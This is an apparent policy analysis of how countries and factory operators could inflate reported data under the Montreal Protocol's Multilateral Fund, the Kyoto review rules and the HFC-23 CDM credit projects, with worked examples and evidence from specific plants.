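In 1994, some Committee members suspected that someone had altered data to put a country below the threshold for Article 5 status, and they wanted rules on correcting data to prevent this. Their suspicion fits the incentive to under-report described earlier, and is not evidence that countries were inflating their baselines.

The Committee also deferred to governments when sources disagreed. When Lebanon's population figures, which affected its consumption per head, differed from those of the United Nations, the Committee advised the Secretariat to use Lebanon's. The Secretariat still handles consumption data in a similar way. If a country's return to the Secretariat differs from its report to the Fund, the Secretariat asks for an explanation, and if the discrepancy remains, it uses the return.

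Trading partners' records offer a more independent test, and they have become more complete. Importing countries named the source of 31 per cent of their imports by weight in 2012, 59 to 65 per cent in the HFC reference years and 72 per cent in 2024. The Secretariat passes these data to the governments concerned and leaves them to follow up discrepancies. In 2026 it offered 71 exporting countries the figures that importing countries had reported, and 25 received them.

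The 27 HCFC revisions show that first reports were often badly wrong, some too high and others too low. They cannot show how common inflation was, because nearly all the cases began with a country's own request, and a government satisfied with an inflated baseline would have had no reason to ask for a revision. About 120 other developing countries do not appear in the table. Their figures may be accurate, or nobody may have had a reason to reopen them.

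### How the Kyoto Protocol treated doubtful figures

Victor expected data quality to matter more for climate agreements than for the ozone treaty, because emissions can be harder to measure than the output of a few industrial chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol included a stricter check. International expert teams reviewed the base-year emissions of every country with a target before that figure fixed its allowances, then reviewed its yearly reports.

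If a team found that an estimate was missing or did not follow the agreed methods, it first asked the country to fix the problem. If the country did not, the team could substitute its own estimate, called an adjustment. The rules required teams to be cautious, which meant erring against the country. Teams chose an estimate on the low side for the base year, so that the country would not receive too many allowances, and one on the high side for 2008 to 2012, so that it would not hand in too few. A country that disagreed could take the matter to the Protocol's compliance committee.

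In an invented example, a country emitted 98 million tonnes in its base year, including 8 million from landfills, and has to cut its emissions by 8 per cent. Its landfill records are poor, and it reports 10 million tonnes from that source. The review team's best estimate is 8 million, but the team lowers that figure by 10 per cent because it is uncertain.

- If nobody checks the report, the base year is 100 million tonnes and the country receives 460 million units over five years.
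- With good records, the base year is 98 million tonnes and the country receives 450.8 million units.
- After the adjustment, landfills count for 7.2 million tonnes, the base year is 97.2 million and the country receives 447.1 million units.

The landfills still emit 8 million tonnes a year in 2008 to 2012. Because the records are still poor, the team adds 10 per cent, and the country has to hand in units for 8.8 million tonnes a year, which is 4 million more over the five years than its landfills emitted. The country has lost 3.7 million units because of poor records in the base year and 4 million because of poor records afterwards. At $10 a unit, it would have been worth spending up to $77 million on measuring the landfills properly.

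By the same numbers, a country that overstates its base year gains 9.2 million extra units if the team misses the overstatement and loses 3.7 million if the team catches it. Leaving aside the later years, the country gains on average from deliberate inflation unless the chance of detection is above 71 per cent. That is a weak penalty, although it deters more than merely restoring the true figure would. The Kyoto check was stronger because the teams reviewed every country with a target, whether or not it asked for a correction.

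Under a rule like this, the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee could have credited Armenia with the 33 tonnes it had documented and left out the other 216. It could also have given the Cook Islands the lower baseline straight away. At present the committee accepts or turns back a request as a whole.

A rule that resolves every doubt downwards falls hardest on the countries with the fewest records. Kyoto's targets applied to industrialised countries, most of which had statistical offices that could answer a review team. But an earthquake in 2024 destroyed some of the company records that Vanuatu needed, and Mali could not obtain invoices or customs papers. Mali reported HFC consumption for 2025 at almost four times its limit. If its true consumption in the reference years was anywhere near what it now claims, such a rule would hold it to a limit it never had a realistic chance of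 meeting.

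## Paying countries to stop: the Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund's grants to developing countries depend partly on their reported consumption. The Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs to a country or firm of giving up a controlled gas. For a maker of air conditioners, these are the cost of new equipment and, for a limited time, the higher cost of running the plant on a replacement refrigerant. An Executive Committee of seven developing and seven developed countries decides which costs qualify. The Multilateral Fund (2010) told the parties that it had approved about $2.5 billion since 1991 for projects meant to end 457,445 ODP-tonnes of production and consumption, or about $5,500 per ODP-tonne.

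### The starting point

The starting point is the total national consumption that the Fund is willing to pay a country to end. When the Committee approves a project, it subtracts the project's tonnes from the starting point, and the Fund stops paying when no tonnes remain. If the starting point is overstated, the country can ask to be paid for ending consumption it never had.

The Committee set the rule for HCFCs in April 2010. Countries that wanted money immediately had no baseline yet, because the reference period ran to the end of that year. The Committee let them choose between their most recently reported consumption and a forecast of their average for 2009 and 2010. A country that had last reported 900 tonnes and forecast 1,100 could use 1,100 as its starting point.

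A stricter rule would use the lower of the two figures, so a country would gain nothing from one high figure unless it raised the other as well. The Committee did not adopt that rule for HCFCs. In a fast-growing country, the lower figure would have left out real consumption that the country still had to end.

Instead, the Committee decided to adjust the starting point if the reported baseline differed from the forecast. If the country in the example reported an average of 1,000 tonnes, its starting point would fall from 1,100 to 1,000. So it would gain nothing from an optimistic forecast, but it could still raise its baseline, and with it the starting point, by inflating its returns for 2009 and 2010. The adjustment also applied only to starting points based on a forecast, so a country whose consumption was falling could choose its last reported figure and keep it.

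### What an overstated tonne earns

The Fund pays different amounts per kilogram, depending on what a country uses the gas for. The table shows the HCFC rates the Committee set in 2010 and what the Fund would pay at those rates for 200 tonnes that did not exist. The rates for factories cover only higher running costs, and the Fund pays for new equipment in addition.

| Use of the gas | Rate per kg | Value of 200 extra tonnes |
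|---|---|---|
| Foam made with HCFC-142b | $1.40 | $280,000 |
| Foam made with HCFC-141b | $1.60 | $320,000 |
| Making commercial refrigerators | $3.80 | $760,000 |
| Servicing existing equipment | $4.50 | $900,000 |
| Making air conditioners | $6.30 | $1,260,000 |

Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, 600 in air-conditioner factories and 400 in servicing (repairing and refilling equipment already in use). It reports 1,200 tonnes, with the extra 200 listed under servicing. If the Fund eventually paid for the whole phase-out at the 2010 rate, the country would receive $900,000 for the false tonnes. If the payments followed the treaty's cuts in 2015, 2020, 2025 and 2030, they would be worth about $460,000 in 2010 at a 5 per cent discount rate. Ending the false consumption would cost nothing, since the country would only have to stop reporting it.

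The rate for air conditioners is higher, but false tonnes are harder to hide in manufacturing, because a factory has an address, a production line and sales records, while servicing is spread over many small workshops. Under the Committee's rules, a country that used more than 360 tonnes of HCFCs had to make its cuts for 2013 and 2015 in manufacturing first, and it got servicing money for those years only if it could clearly show that it needed it. This delays the reward for inflating the servicing figure but does not remove it.

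A country can also gain without changing its total. If it reported 200 tonnes used in servicing as used in air-conditioner production, the rate for those tonnes would rise by $1.80 a kilogram, adding $360,000 before any money for equipment. An auditor who compared only national totals with import records would find nothing wrong.

A small error in a large country's baseline can be worth millions of dollars. In the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, China agreed to cut its HCFC consumption to 16,978.9 ODP-tonnes by 2015. If that was the treaty's limit of 90 per cent of baseline, China's baseline was about 18,865 ODP-tonnes. An overstatement of 1 per cent would equal about 3,400 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth $15 million at the servicing rate.

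The money does not always go to whoever raised the figure. Servicing grants pay for tools and for training technicians and customs officers, so an importer who bought extra gas in 2010 would not receive that money. But a grant for converting a factory goes to the firm that owns it and grows with the factory's consumption.

### Small consumers

Countries that use up to 360 tonnes in servicing receive a fixed sum that depends on their band. The table gives the HCFC sums for countries that committed to the 2020 cut, and the current HFC sums for the 10 per cent cut due in 2029, which the Multilateral Fund (2025) listed in its report to the parties.

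| Servicing use in the reference period, tonnes | HCFC funding up to 2020 | HFC funding for the 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | $164,500 | $135,000 |
| 15 to 40 | $210,000 | $145,000 |
| 40 to 80 | $280,000 | $158,000 |
| 80 to 120 | $315,000 | $170,000 |
| 120 to 160 | $332,500 | $180,000 |
| 160 to 200 | $350,000 | $190,000 |
| 200 to 300 | $560,000 | $325,000 |
| 300 to 320 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
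| 320 to 360 | $630,000 | $360,000 |

Extra tonnes within a band don't increase a country's payment. A country that reports 290 tonnes of HFCs gets the same as one that reports 210. But a country that moves from 199 tonnes to 200 gains $135,000, and under the HCFC rules it would have gained $210,000. An auditor should therefore look closely at countries that report just over 200 tonnes.

The Committee adopted the HCFC bands with more than eight months of the reference period left, so an importer or ministry could still have aimed for the next band. It adopted the HFC bands in 2023, after the reference period had ended for most developing countries. Those countries could no longer import more to reach a higher band, but any country that asks to revise its 2020–2022 figures now knows the exact thresholds.

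### Cut-off dates

If the Fund paid to convert any factory that used a controlled gas, a firm could build a cheap plant just to be paid for converting it. The Committee therefore refuses to pay for converting HCFC capacity installed after 21 September 2007. It chose this cut-off in April 2010, two and a half years after the date had passed, so no firm could rush to build before it.

For HFCs, the cut-off is 1 January 2020 for countries whose reference period is 2020 to 2022, and 1 January 2024 for those with 2024 to 2026. The parties set these dates in a decision when they adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, so firms in the first, larger group had more than three years to install HFC lines that would qualify for funding. Ordinary growth would also have led firms to build in those years, so new plants from 2017 to 2019 are not evidence of manipulation. But announcing the cut-off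 in advance removed much of its protection against manipulation.

Firms that switched from HCFCs to strongly warming HFCs at their own expense can also receive money for a further conversion, if they made the first switch before 2025. The Committee adopted this rule in December 2024, leaving firms less than a month to act on it. However, governments had been discussing the guidelines since 2017, so some firms may have expected the rule.

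A cut-off date for equipment does not limit how heavily a firm uses it. A factory built in 2005 could add a shift in 2009, use more HCFC-22 and claim the higher figure as its normal consumption. Several years of production records would reveal a sudden rise. In at least one case, when countries want money for compressor makers, the Committee requires three years of production and export data.

### Surveys before a plan

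In 2007 the parties told the Committee to help developing countries carry out surveys to establish more reliable HCFC baselines. A survey compares the national total with what individual firms say they use. It finds importers and users missing from the customs figures, and it can show that a ministry copied an old estimate or counted a shipment twice.

Some countries had not counted the HCFC-141b in imported polyols, the pre-mixed liquids that led North Macedonia to revise its figure. If they wanted money for ending that use, the Committee required them to list by name the foam firms that existed before the 2007 cut-off, along with the amount of HCFC-141b in the polyols those firms used. Their starting points could then include yearly imports from 2007 to 2009. The Fund would not pay for anything left off the list.

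This gave governments a reason to list every firm, including doubtful ones, but it also gave inspectors addresses to visit. Even with a list, surveys have a weakness, because the firms that answer may receive grants based on their answers. A survey is more convincing when suppliers' sales records match the users' claims.

### Verification before each payment

The Fund pays for a phase-out plan in instalments, called tranches. Under the agreement the Committee drafted for HCFC plans, a country gets the next tranche only if it has kept to its consumption limits, an independent organisation has verified this, and the country has made significant progress with earlier projects and spent more than 20 per cent of the previous tranche. If the country exceeds a limit, the Committee can withhold the money and deduct a set amount for each ODP-tonne above the limit.

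Verification prevents a country from collecting money for cuts it didn't make, but it may not detect an inflated baseline. The country in the example uses 1,000 tonnes and has a baseline of 1,200 and a 2015 limit of 1,080. A careful verifier would confirm that it used 1,000 tonnes, and the country would receive its money without having cut anything.

The verified figures would still be useful to an auditor. If a country's use falls well below its starting point before its projects have had time to work, the country may never have used as much as the starting point indicates. The draft agreement does not provide for lowering the starting point in that case.

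How the verifier is chosen is another weakness. The agency that runs the plan, such as the World Bank or the United Nations Development Programme, selects the verifying organisation after consulting the country. The agency earns a fee for its work, and such fees made up about a tenth of the money the Fund had approved by 2010. Both the country and the agency therefore benefit when the verifier finds that the country met its limits.

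For countries with HCFC baselines of 360 tonnes or less, the Committee checks a sample of 20 per cent each year. If it drew the sample at random each year, a country would have about a one-in-three chance of going unchecked for five years. Since these countries receive fixed sums, an error in one country's data would usually cost the Fund little.

### Audits of factories that close

The Fund also pays countries to close the factories that make the gases. Under the HFC rules, this money can cover lost profits, payments to laid-off workers and the cost of dismantling plants. An owner who overstates a factory's output could claim more lost profit. In 2009 and 2010 the Committee asked countries that were ready to end HCFC production to submit data on each plant and request an audit, and it adopted terms for technical audits based on those it had used for CFC factories.

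Auditors can check a factory's claimed output against its raw materials. Factories make CFC-12 from carbon tetrachloride, and each tonne of CFC-12 requires at least 1.27 tonnes of it. A factory that claims to have made 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 but bought only 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride could have made at most about 790 tonnes from that purchase. It may also have used old stock, but the owner would have to show where the extra carbon tetrachloride came from.

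The most detailed conditions concern China and India, which had agreed to end CFC production in return for money from the Fund. In 2010 the Committee let them make pharmaceutical-grade CFCs for export to countries that still needed them for asthma inhalers. The factories also produced CFCs that were not pure enough for inhalers, and someone could have sold these illegally. The Committee asked for records of the following:

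- the inhaler makers' orders and invoices, and the approvals of both governments;
- the raw materials used in each production run;
- the amounts of pure and impure CFC that came out, and proof that the impure part had been destroyed;
- the export papers, and an audit of all these records.

The World Bank was to carry out the audits, and the Fund's secretariat was to ask the importing country how much had arrived. The producing country had to pay for destroying the impure CFCs, and the Committee could impose a penalty if that country had made too much.

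Even thorough audits cover only the factories that auditors know about. IGSD (2023) notes that atmospheric monitoring later detected unexpected and persistent CFC-11 emissions, which the Committee then had to address.

### Cases in which the Fund lowered a figure

The main text of the 2010 report, which covers three meetings of the Committee, does not mention any country whose starting point the Committee reduced for being inflated, or any factory whose claimed capacity an auditor found too high. The Committee did tell the agencies to cut the tonnages in their business plans wherever these exceeded a country's calculated starting point, and it imposed one penalty for non-compliance, but neither action shows that anyone had inflated a figure. Audits of individual factories would be the best place to find such a case, but the report does not summarise their results.

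The Philippines comes closest to a clear case of baseline inflation. The parties lowered its baseline by about 46 ODP-tonnes, almost to the level it had already agreed with the Fund's Executive Committee. If the whole reduction had been HCFC-22, it would have been about 840 tonnes, worth $3.8 million in funding at the servicing rate. Guinea also agreed to lower its HCFC baseline as part of a plan for the Fund, and seems to have done so. In both cases the Fund's involvement led to a lower figure, but nobody established that the earlier figure was deliberately inflated.

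### The present rules for HFCs

The parties asked for guidelines on HFC funding within two years of the Kigali Amendment, but the Committee agreed on most of them only in December 2024. In the Multilateral Fund's *Decision 81/67*, it had asked its secretariat for a paper on the method for setting HFC starting points. By May 2025 it had decided to measure them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but had put off setting their size until its last meeting of 2029. Small consumers that use HFCs only in servicing will not have a starting point, because they receive the fixed sums in the table above.

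Because of the delay, the Committee could still apply the stricter rule it did not use for HCFCs and set each starting point at the lower of the baseline-year average and more recent consumption. By 2029 it will have several years of consumption figures from after the reference period. If governments expected 2028 to count, they would have a reason to keep consumption high through that year. The Committee could avoid this by using only years that have already ended when it announces the rule.

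Countries that use between 360 and 25,000 tonnes in servicing can receive up to $5.10 for each kilogram they cut. For the first cut, of 10 per cent, a country with 1,000 tonnes would get up to $510,000, and if it had reported 1,200 tonnes it would get up to $612,000. If this calculation gives less than $360,000, a country can receive $360,000 instead, so extra tonnes between 360 and about 700 bring no more money for this cut.

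Factories can receive more for each kilogram, up to $9.00 for converting a foam plant, $13.60 for a plant that makes residential air conditioners and $16.50 for one that makes commercial refrigerators. Small firms get higher limits, which can make it profitable to report less. A foam maker that uses 20 tonnes qualifies for an extra 40 per cent and can receive up to $252,000. One that uses 21 tonnes can receive only $189,000, and would need to use 28 tonnes to match the smaller firm.

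To make the 15-tonne threshold in refrigeration and air conditioning harder to evade, the Committee counts the whole firm's consumption, not just that of one production line. It also excludes firms that make more than 40,000 units a year or are wholly or partly owned by a multinational.

To get money for the servicing sector, countries must show that they need it to reach the 10 per cent cut. Applied strictly, this condition would weaken the case for paying a country whose baseline was too high, since it could meet its limit without doing anything. But most of the phase-down plans that EIA counted leave room for HFC use to grow, so the condition has not kept such countries out. The Fund offers small consumers 20 per cent more if they promise to cut a tenth of what they actually used. A country that used 150 tonnes would get an extra $36,000 for promising to cut 15 tonnes, or $2.40 per kilogram.

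### Rewards for high figures and money for records

The Fund also pays for much of the work that makes inflation detectable. By mid-2010 it had approved $85 million for the offices that run ozone policy in 144 developing countries, about 3 per cent of all its approvals. That averaged just under $600,000 per country over almost twenty years. These offices collect the yearly data, and many issue import licences. The Committee renewed their funding in 2010 at existing levels, so the officials who compiled the HCFC returns did not increase their own budgets by reporting more. The prospect of losing the money can also make a government report, as it did in Mauritania.

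For countries that consume little, the Fund's benefit probably outweighs the risk. Most of them gain nothing from reporting a few extra tonnes, and without the Fund some might have no office to check invoices. Larger countries can earn more by inflating their data, and their governments could often afford to keep records themselves, so the case for funding them depends on how well the Fund checks the starting point. The Committee could reduce the reward for inflated data without closing any offices if it kept funding them separately and paid only for cuts from consumption that an independent verifier has confirmed.

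## Paying for destroyed emissions: the HFC-23 projects

The Multilateral Fund paid roughly what it cost to phase out a gas, whereas the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) paid the market price of the emissions avoided. For HFC-23, a waste gas from making HCFC-22, that price was far higher than the cost of burning the gas. By mid-2010, 22 projects that burned HFC-23 had earned 52 per cent of all CDM credits issued, according to *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* by the Meth Panel, which gives technical advice to the CDM's Executive Board.

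### How the method turned waste gas into credits

The Executive Board, the United Nations body that approved projects and issued credits, calculated the credits with a method called AM0001. Version 5 appears in the CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*. It assumes that, unless a law requires otherwise, the factory would have released all its HFC-23 into the air. Leaving out such laws, the calculation has two steps:

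Creditable HFC-23 = eligible HCFC-22 output × waste rate

Credits = creditable HFC-23 burned × 11,700 − emissions caused by the burning

The multiplier is 11,700 because the Kyoto Protocol's rules counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The last term is tiny because burning a tonne of HFC-23 produces about 0.63 tonnes of carbon dioxide, plus the emissions from the fuel and power used.

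The Board knew that operators might make more waste in order to burn it, so version 5 limited what they could claim:

- Eligible output was the year's actual output or the highest yearly output in three reference years, whichever was lower. The reference years were normally 2002 to 2004.
- The waste rate could not exceed the lowest yearly rate in the same three years, and never 3 per cent. A plant without enough records got 1.5 per cent.
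- Only plants that had run for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 qualified, so nobody could build a factory to earn credits.

Suppose a plant has a waste-rate limit of 3 per cent and makes 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, all of it eligible. At a waste rate of 1.5 per cent it forms 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 3.51 million credits a year. At 3 per cent it forms 600 tonnes and earns 7.02 million, so running less efficiently doubles its credits. But if the plant had reached 1.5 per cent in any of its reference years, that would be its limit and the extra waste would earn nothing. The method therefore prevented plants from earning credits for waste above their past rates, but gave them an incentive not to improve on those rates.

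Operators could inflate the output limit more easily than the waste limit. One year of high output was enough to raise the output limit, because the method took the highest year, whereas raising the waste limit required a high rate in all three years. The United Nations announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003, and the reference period ran to the end of 2004, so operators had at least a year in which extra output could count towards the output limit.

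*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) cites evidence from Michael Wara, a lawyer who studied the carbon market, that plants raised their output or waste rates in this period. The paper also calculates what the baselines of 12 plants would have been if output had followed forecasts from 2002 onwards. The actual baselines brought 9 to 14 per cent more credits than those baselines would have. However, China's HCFC-22 output grew much faster than the forecast the paper used, so ordinary growth could explain some or all of the difference.

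### The price of a credit and the cost of burning

At $10 a credit, the extra 3.51 million credits in the example are worth about $35 million a year. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, the 2010 request to change the method, estimated the running cost of burning HFC-23 at about $0.08 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At that rate, burning the extra 300 tonnes of HFC-23 would cost about $280,000.

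The operator also loses some product, because HFC-23 forms when HCFC-22 reacts too far. Making 300 tonnes of HFC-23 uses up about 370 tonnes of HCFC-22, which was worth roughly $430,000 at the 2008 price in China of 8,000 yuan (about $1,150) a tonne. The Meth Panel correctly pointed out that operators have a commercial reason to keep the waste rate low, but at these prices the lost product was worth little more than 1 per cent of the credits.

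China taxed the revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65 per cent, which would leave about $12 million of the $35 million, still 17 times the combined cost of burning the gas and the lost product. A burner cost about $13.6 million to install, according to Munnings and colleagues. Even after the tax, a plant earning 7.02 million credits a year would recover that cost in less than seven months.

In *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), Wara valued the HFC-23 credits expected across the whole programme by 2012 at about €4.7 billion and put the cost of the cuts at less than €100 million. This gap gave operators a strong motive to generate waste, though it does not prove that the cuts were false, since a real reduction can be overpriced. At a waste rate of 3 per cent, each tonne of HCFC-22 brought in $3,510 in credits before tax, about three times the refrigerant's lowest selling price in 2008.

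### What the registered plants did

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, tested whether operators acted on this motive by comparing plants' HFC-23 production when they could and could not claim credits. Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits, and the CDM's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

The 2010 request to revise the method contains a similar plant-by-plant analysis. It covers 19 registered projects, 17 of which had received credits by February 2010, and about 160 of their monitoring reports. Two plants used up their eligible output before the end of a crediting year and kept producing for a whole monitoring period without earning credits.

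Changshu Haike in China had a waste rate of between 1.64 and 1.87 per cent in 2002 to 2004, so it could claim credits for a rate of up to 1.64 per cent. From December 2008 to April 2009, when it could earn no credits, its waste rate averaged 1.1 per cent. Quimobásicos in Mexico had a rate of 2.44 to 2.53 per cent in its reference years. Its rate also fell well below its limit when it could earn no credits and was higher when it could.

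Changshu Haike expected to earn 3.5 million credits a year. If its waste rate would have been 1.1 per cent without the CDM, about a third of those credits, or 1.15 million a year, were for destroying waste that the plant would not otherwise have produced.

Eleven other plants kept their waste rates at or just above the limit, although the rates at most plants had varied much more in the reference years. So many plants are unlikely to have done this by chance. Another plant, project 449, reported a rate below its limit in its first monitoring report and above it in every later one, perhaps because its operators realised they were losing credits. The rates at three plants moved above and below their limits, so not all operators were setting their rates to earn more credits.

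Output also tracked the crediting rules. The Meth Panel counted 12 plants that stopped production on reaching their output limit, two that produced less than the limit and six that produced more. One Chinese plant, project 767, made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit. It then cut back, shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

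The stoppages are weaker evidence than the waste rates. An operator who has to close for maintenance every year would do so when a day's output is worth least, which would change when the plant produced but not how much it made over the year. But the stoppages may also mean that some of the HCFC-22 was worth making only for the credits. The price of HCFC-22 in China fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, even though raw materials had become more expensive. Carbon Market Watch suggested that subsidised output had helped push the price down, though that year's financial crisis could also have done so.

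If the credits did lead plants to produce more, the extra HCFC-22 probably replaced output elsewhere, since operators had no reason to release a gas they could sell. About a third of world production came from industrialised countries, where most plants already destroyed their HFC-23. Moving a tonne of output from such a plant to a CDM plant created waste that would not otherwise have existed, and the CDM plant then earned credits for burning it. Another third came from newer plants in developing countries that did not qualify for credits. The effect of displacing their output depends on their waste rates, and atmospheric measurements gave conflicting estimates of 2.9 and 3.7 per cent.

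The CDM may also have raised baselines under the Montreal Protocol, because these plants were still earning credits in 2009 and 2010, the reference years for HCFCs. If the credits led a plant to sell more HCFC-22 as refrigerant in those years, its country's production baseline would have risen.

### The Ulsan plant

The Board modelled AM0001 on a project proposed by the operators of a plant at Ulsan in South Korea. The first versions of the method set no limit on output based on past production. CDM Watch (2010), now Carbon Market Watch, reported that the plant had made between about 1,000 and 4,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year from 2001 to 2005. The operators forecast in their application that they would make about 4,111 tonnes. After the Board registered the project in 2005, output rose to about 7,000 tonnes.

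When the CDM Executive Board agreed to review the project, it asked whether the method had properly allowed for the plan to increase production, according to the Board's *HFC 23 Decomposition Project in Ulsan*. The plant was already growing before registration, and demand might have raised its output to 7,000 tonnes anyway. But the operators had forecast far less, and without an output limit every extra tonne of HCFC-22 brought more credits.

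The United Nations climate secretariat's *HFC Decomposition Project in Ulsan* lists 937,238 credits issued to the project for the 27 months from January 2003 to March 2005, and 740,585 for January to March 2007 alone, about seven times as many per month. Output did not rise nearly as much, so the plant had probably burned only part of its waste in the first period.

### The Russian plants

Russia's HFC-23 projects came under Joint Implementation, another Kyoto Protocol mechanism, which credited projects in countries that had emission caps. The host country had to convert one of its own allowances into each credit, which should have discouraged it from issuing too many. But Russia had billions of surplus allowances, so it could issue excess credits and still meet its cap.

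Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied Russian plants that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another strong greenhouse gas. In 2011 the operators of three projects removed safeguards from their project documents. They then raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels and earned more credits, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that waste gas increased dramatically between 2008 and 2013 at the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region and at a HaloPolymer plant.

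*Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (Physics Today, 2015) reported that HCFC-22 output did not rise to match the increase in HFC-23, so growing demand for the refrigerant cannot explain the extra HFC-23. Schneider put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits from four Russian plants since 2011.

This is stronger evidence of manipulation than the data from the CDM plants, because the waste rose at the same plants after their operators removed the safeguards. The rates stayed near past levels in China but went well beyond them in Russia. The comparison suggests that AM0001's limits prevented a good deal of inflation, even if they were too generous.

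### Technical reasons for a changing waste rate

A plant's waste rate can change without anyone trying to earn credits. The Meth Panel noted that it depends on how hard the plant is running, the type and age of the catalyst, and other operating conditions. Swing plants, which can switch between making HCFC-22 and CFCs, tend to have higher rates because their design is a compromise. Among the registered projects for which Carbon Market Watch had information, the rate was about half a percentage point higher at swing plants.

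These reasons explain differences between plants better than they explain Changshu Haike's fall to 1.1 per cent. The plant's output was in its typical range during those months, so a change in how hard it was running is an unlikely cause. A fresh catalyst could have lowered the rate, but the plant would have had to install it just as the credits ran out, and something similar would have had to happen in Mexico. Still, only two plants provide this comparison, for one monitoring period each.

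The weighted average waste rate at the 12 plants Munnings and colleagues studied fell from 3.2 per cent in 2002 to 2.83 per cent in 2012. This is consistent with gradual improvement, but it cannot show whether the rate would have fallen further without the credits. US plants that had adjusted their processes to reduce the waste had rates of 1.5 to 3 per cent, so some of the CDM plants could probably have reached lower rates.

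### Did the credits exceed the real cuts?

The method could also award too few credits. If a plant's HCFC-22 output exceeded its limit and it burned all its waste HFC-23, it earned no credits for part of the reduction. Munnings and colleagues weighed these missing credits against the excess credits for 11 plants in China and one in Mexico between 2006 and 2013. These plants accounted for about 84 per cent of the HFC-23 that the CDM covered.

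They started with each plant's HFC-23 in 2002, projected it along three paths, and compared the result with the plant's baseline. Credits for HFC-23 above the projected path were excess, and cuts in HFC-23 above the baseline were unpaid. The table gives the results, in tonnes of HFC-23, for the baselines the plants received. The plants earned credits for 41,527 tonnes in every row.

| Assumed emissions without the CDM | Credited but not real | Real but not credited | Net excess |
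|---|---|---|---|
| Low: plants start to burn the gas anyway from 2005 | 11,484 | 3,507 | 7,977 |
| Intermediate: up 25% by 2007, then level | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High: almost triple by 2013 | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues favour the intermediate path and conclude that the projects had little net effect on emissions. Their result depends mainly on this choice, because the estimates range from a large excess to a very large unpaid cut, depending on the path. The intermediate path rests on one expert's judgement of how much an individual plant might grow. The high path applies the growth expected across all developing countries to plants that already existed in 2002, although much of that growth would come from new factories.

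The low path also seems unlikely. Munnings and colleagues found no plant in a developing country that had installed a burner outside the CDM, and no law in China or Mexico that required one. They also calculated the net excess under a harsher assumption, that the Mexican plant and project 767 would have produced no HFC-23 without credits. On the intermediate path, this gives 2,736 tonnes, equal to 32 million credits.

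None of the three paths accounts for the possibility that these plants would have had lower waste rates without the credits. If their rates would have been a fifth lower, the total on the intermediate path would fall to about 33,200 tonnes, and the plants would have earned credits for about 8,300 tonnes too many, or 97 million excess credits. The one-fifth reduction is only illustrative, but it is smaller than the drop of about a third at Changshu Haike.

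The unpaid cuts are real only if the plants burned gas that earned them no credits. Carbon Market Watch found that some plants appeared to release the ineligible gas. But Munnings and colleagues cite a study of the monitoring reports that found the plants had destroyed on average 20 per cent more HFC-23 than they received credits for, so many must have burned the ineligible gas as well. If all the plants had released it, the intermediate case would show an excess of 5,926 tonnes, or 69 million credits.

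Each tonne of HFC-23 burned earned 11,700 credits, but the later scientific estimate that Munnings and colleagues use makes a tonne equal to 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide. By that estimate, the method gave too few credits per tonne, which favoured the climate in every case. Their comparison leaves out this difference because it is made in tonnes of HFC-23. When the difference is included, the intermediate case becomes a net cut of about 129 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the case with waste rates a fifth lower has a net effect close to zero.

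The projects as a whole therefore probably did not raise global emissions much, and may have lowered them, unless the credits led to much extra production. There is evidence of manipulation at particular plants, but much of the waste gas they burned would have been produced without the credits. Buyers paid far more than the reductions cost.

### Repairing the method

The 2010 request to revise the method proposed crediting every plant at a waste rate of 0.2 per cent, far below what any of them had achieved. Plants would earn too few credits to profit from making more waste, but enough to cover the running cost of burning the gas. The table shows how much the 20,000-tonne plant would have earned under each proposed limit at $10 a credit.

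| Highest waste rate credited | Credits a year | Value per tonne of HCFC-22 made |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (old limit) | 7.02 million | $3,510 |
| 1.4% | 3.28 million | $1,640 |
| 1% | 2.34 million | $1,170 |
| 0.2% | 0.47 million | $234 |

The Board suspended the method in 2010 and held back credits while it investigated. In November it released them to 12 projects and put off a decision on renewing the Ulsan project, according to Bloomberg (2010). The Meth Panel's new version left the Board to choose between limits of 1 and 1.4 per cent, according to CDM Watch (2011). The panel had considered 1.4 per cent to be the level achievable with the best available technology, but Changshu Haike had already achieved a lower one.

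The CDM Executive Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* set the limit at 1 per cent or the lowest rate the plant had ever reached, whichever was lower. It also replaced the highest past output with the average of three years, so a single inflated year counted for a third as much. When a project renewed its crediting period, its operators had to check the data from all registered projects. If any plant had averaged less than 1 per cent for a month or more, the limit fell to that rate.

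The limit of 1 per cent removed nearly all the reward for raising the waste rate, since few plants could get below it. But a plant that did would lower its own later payments, so it had a reason not to try. Plants also still had an incentive to make more HCFC-22. At $10 a credit, a tonne of eligible output brought credits worth about as much as the refrigerant's lowest price in 2008. The 0.2 per cent limit would have cut that to about a fifth of the refrigerant's price.

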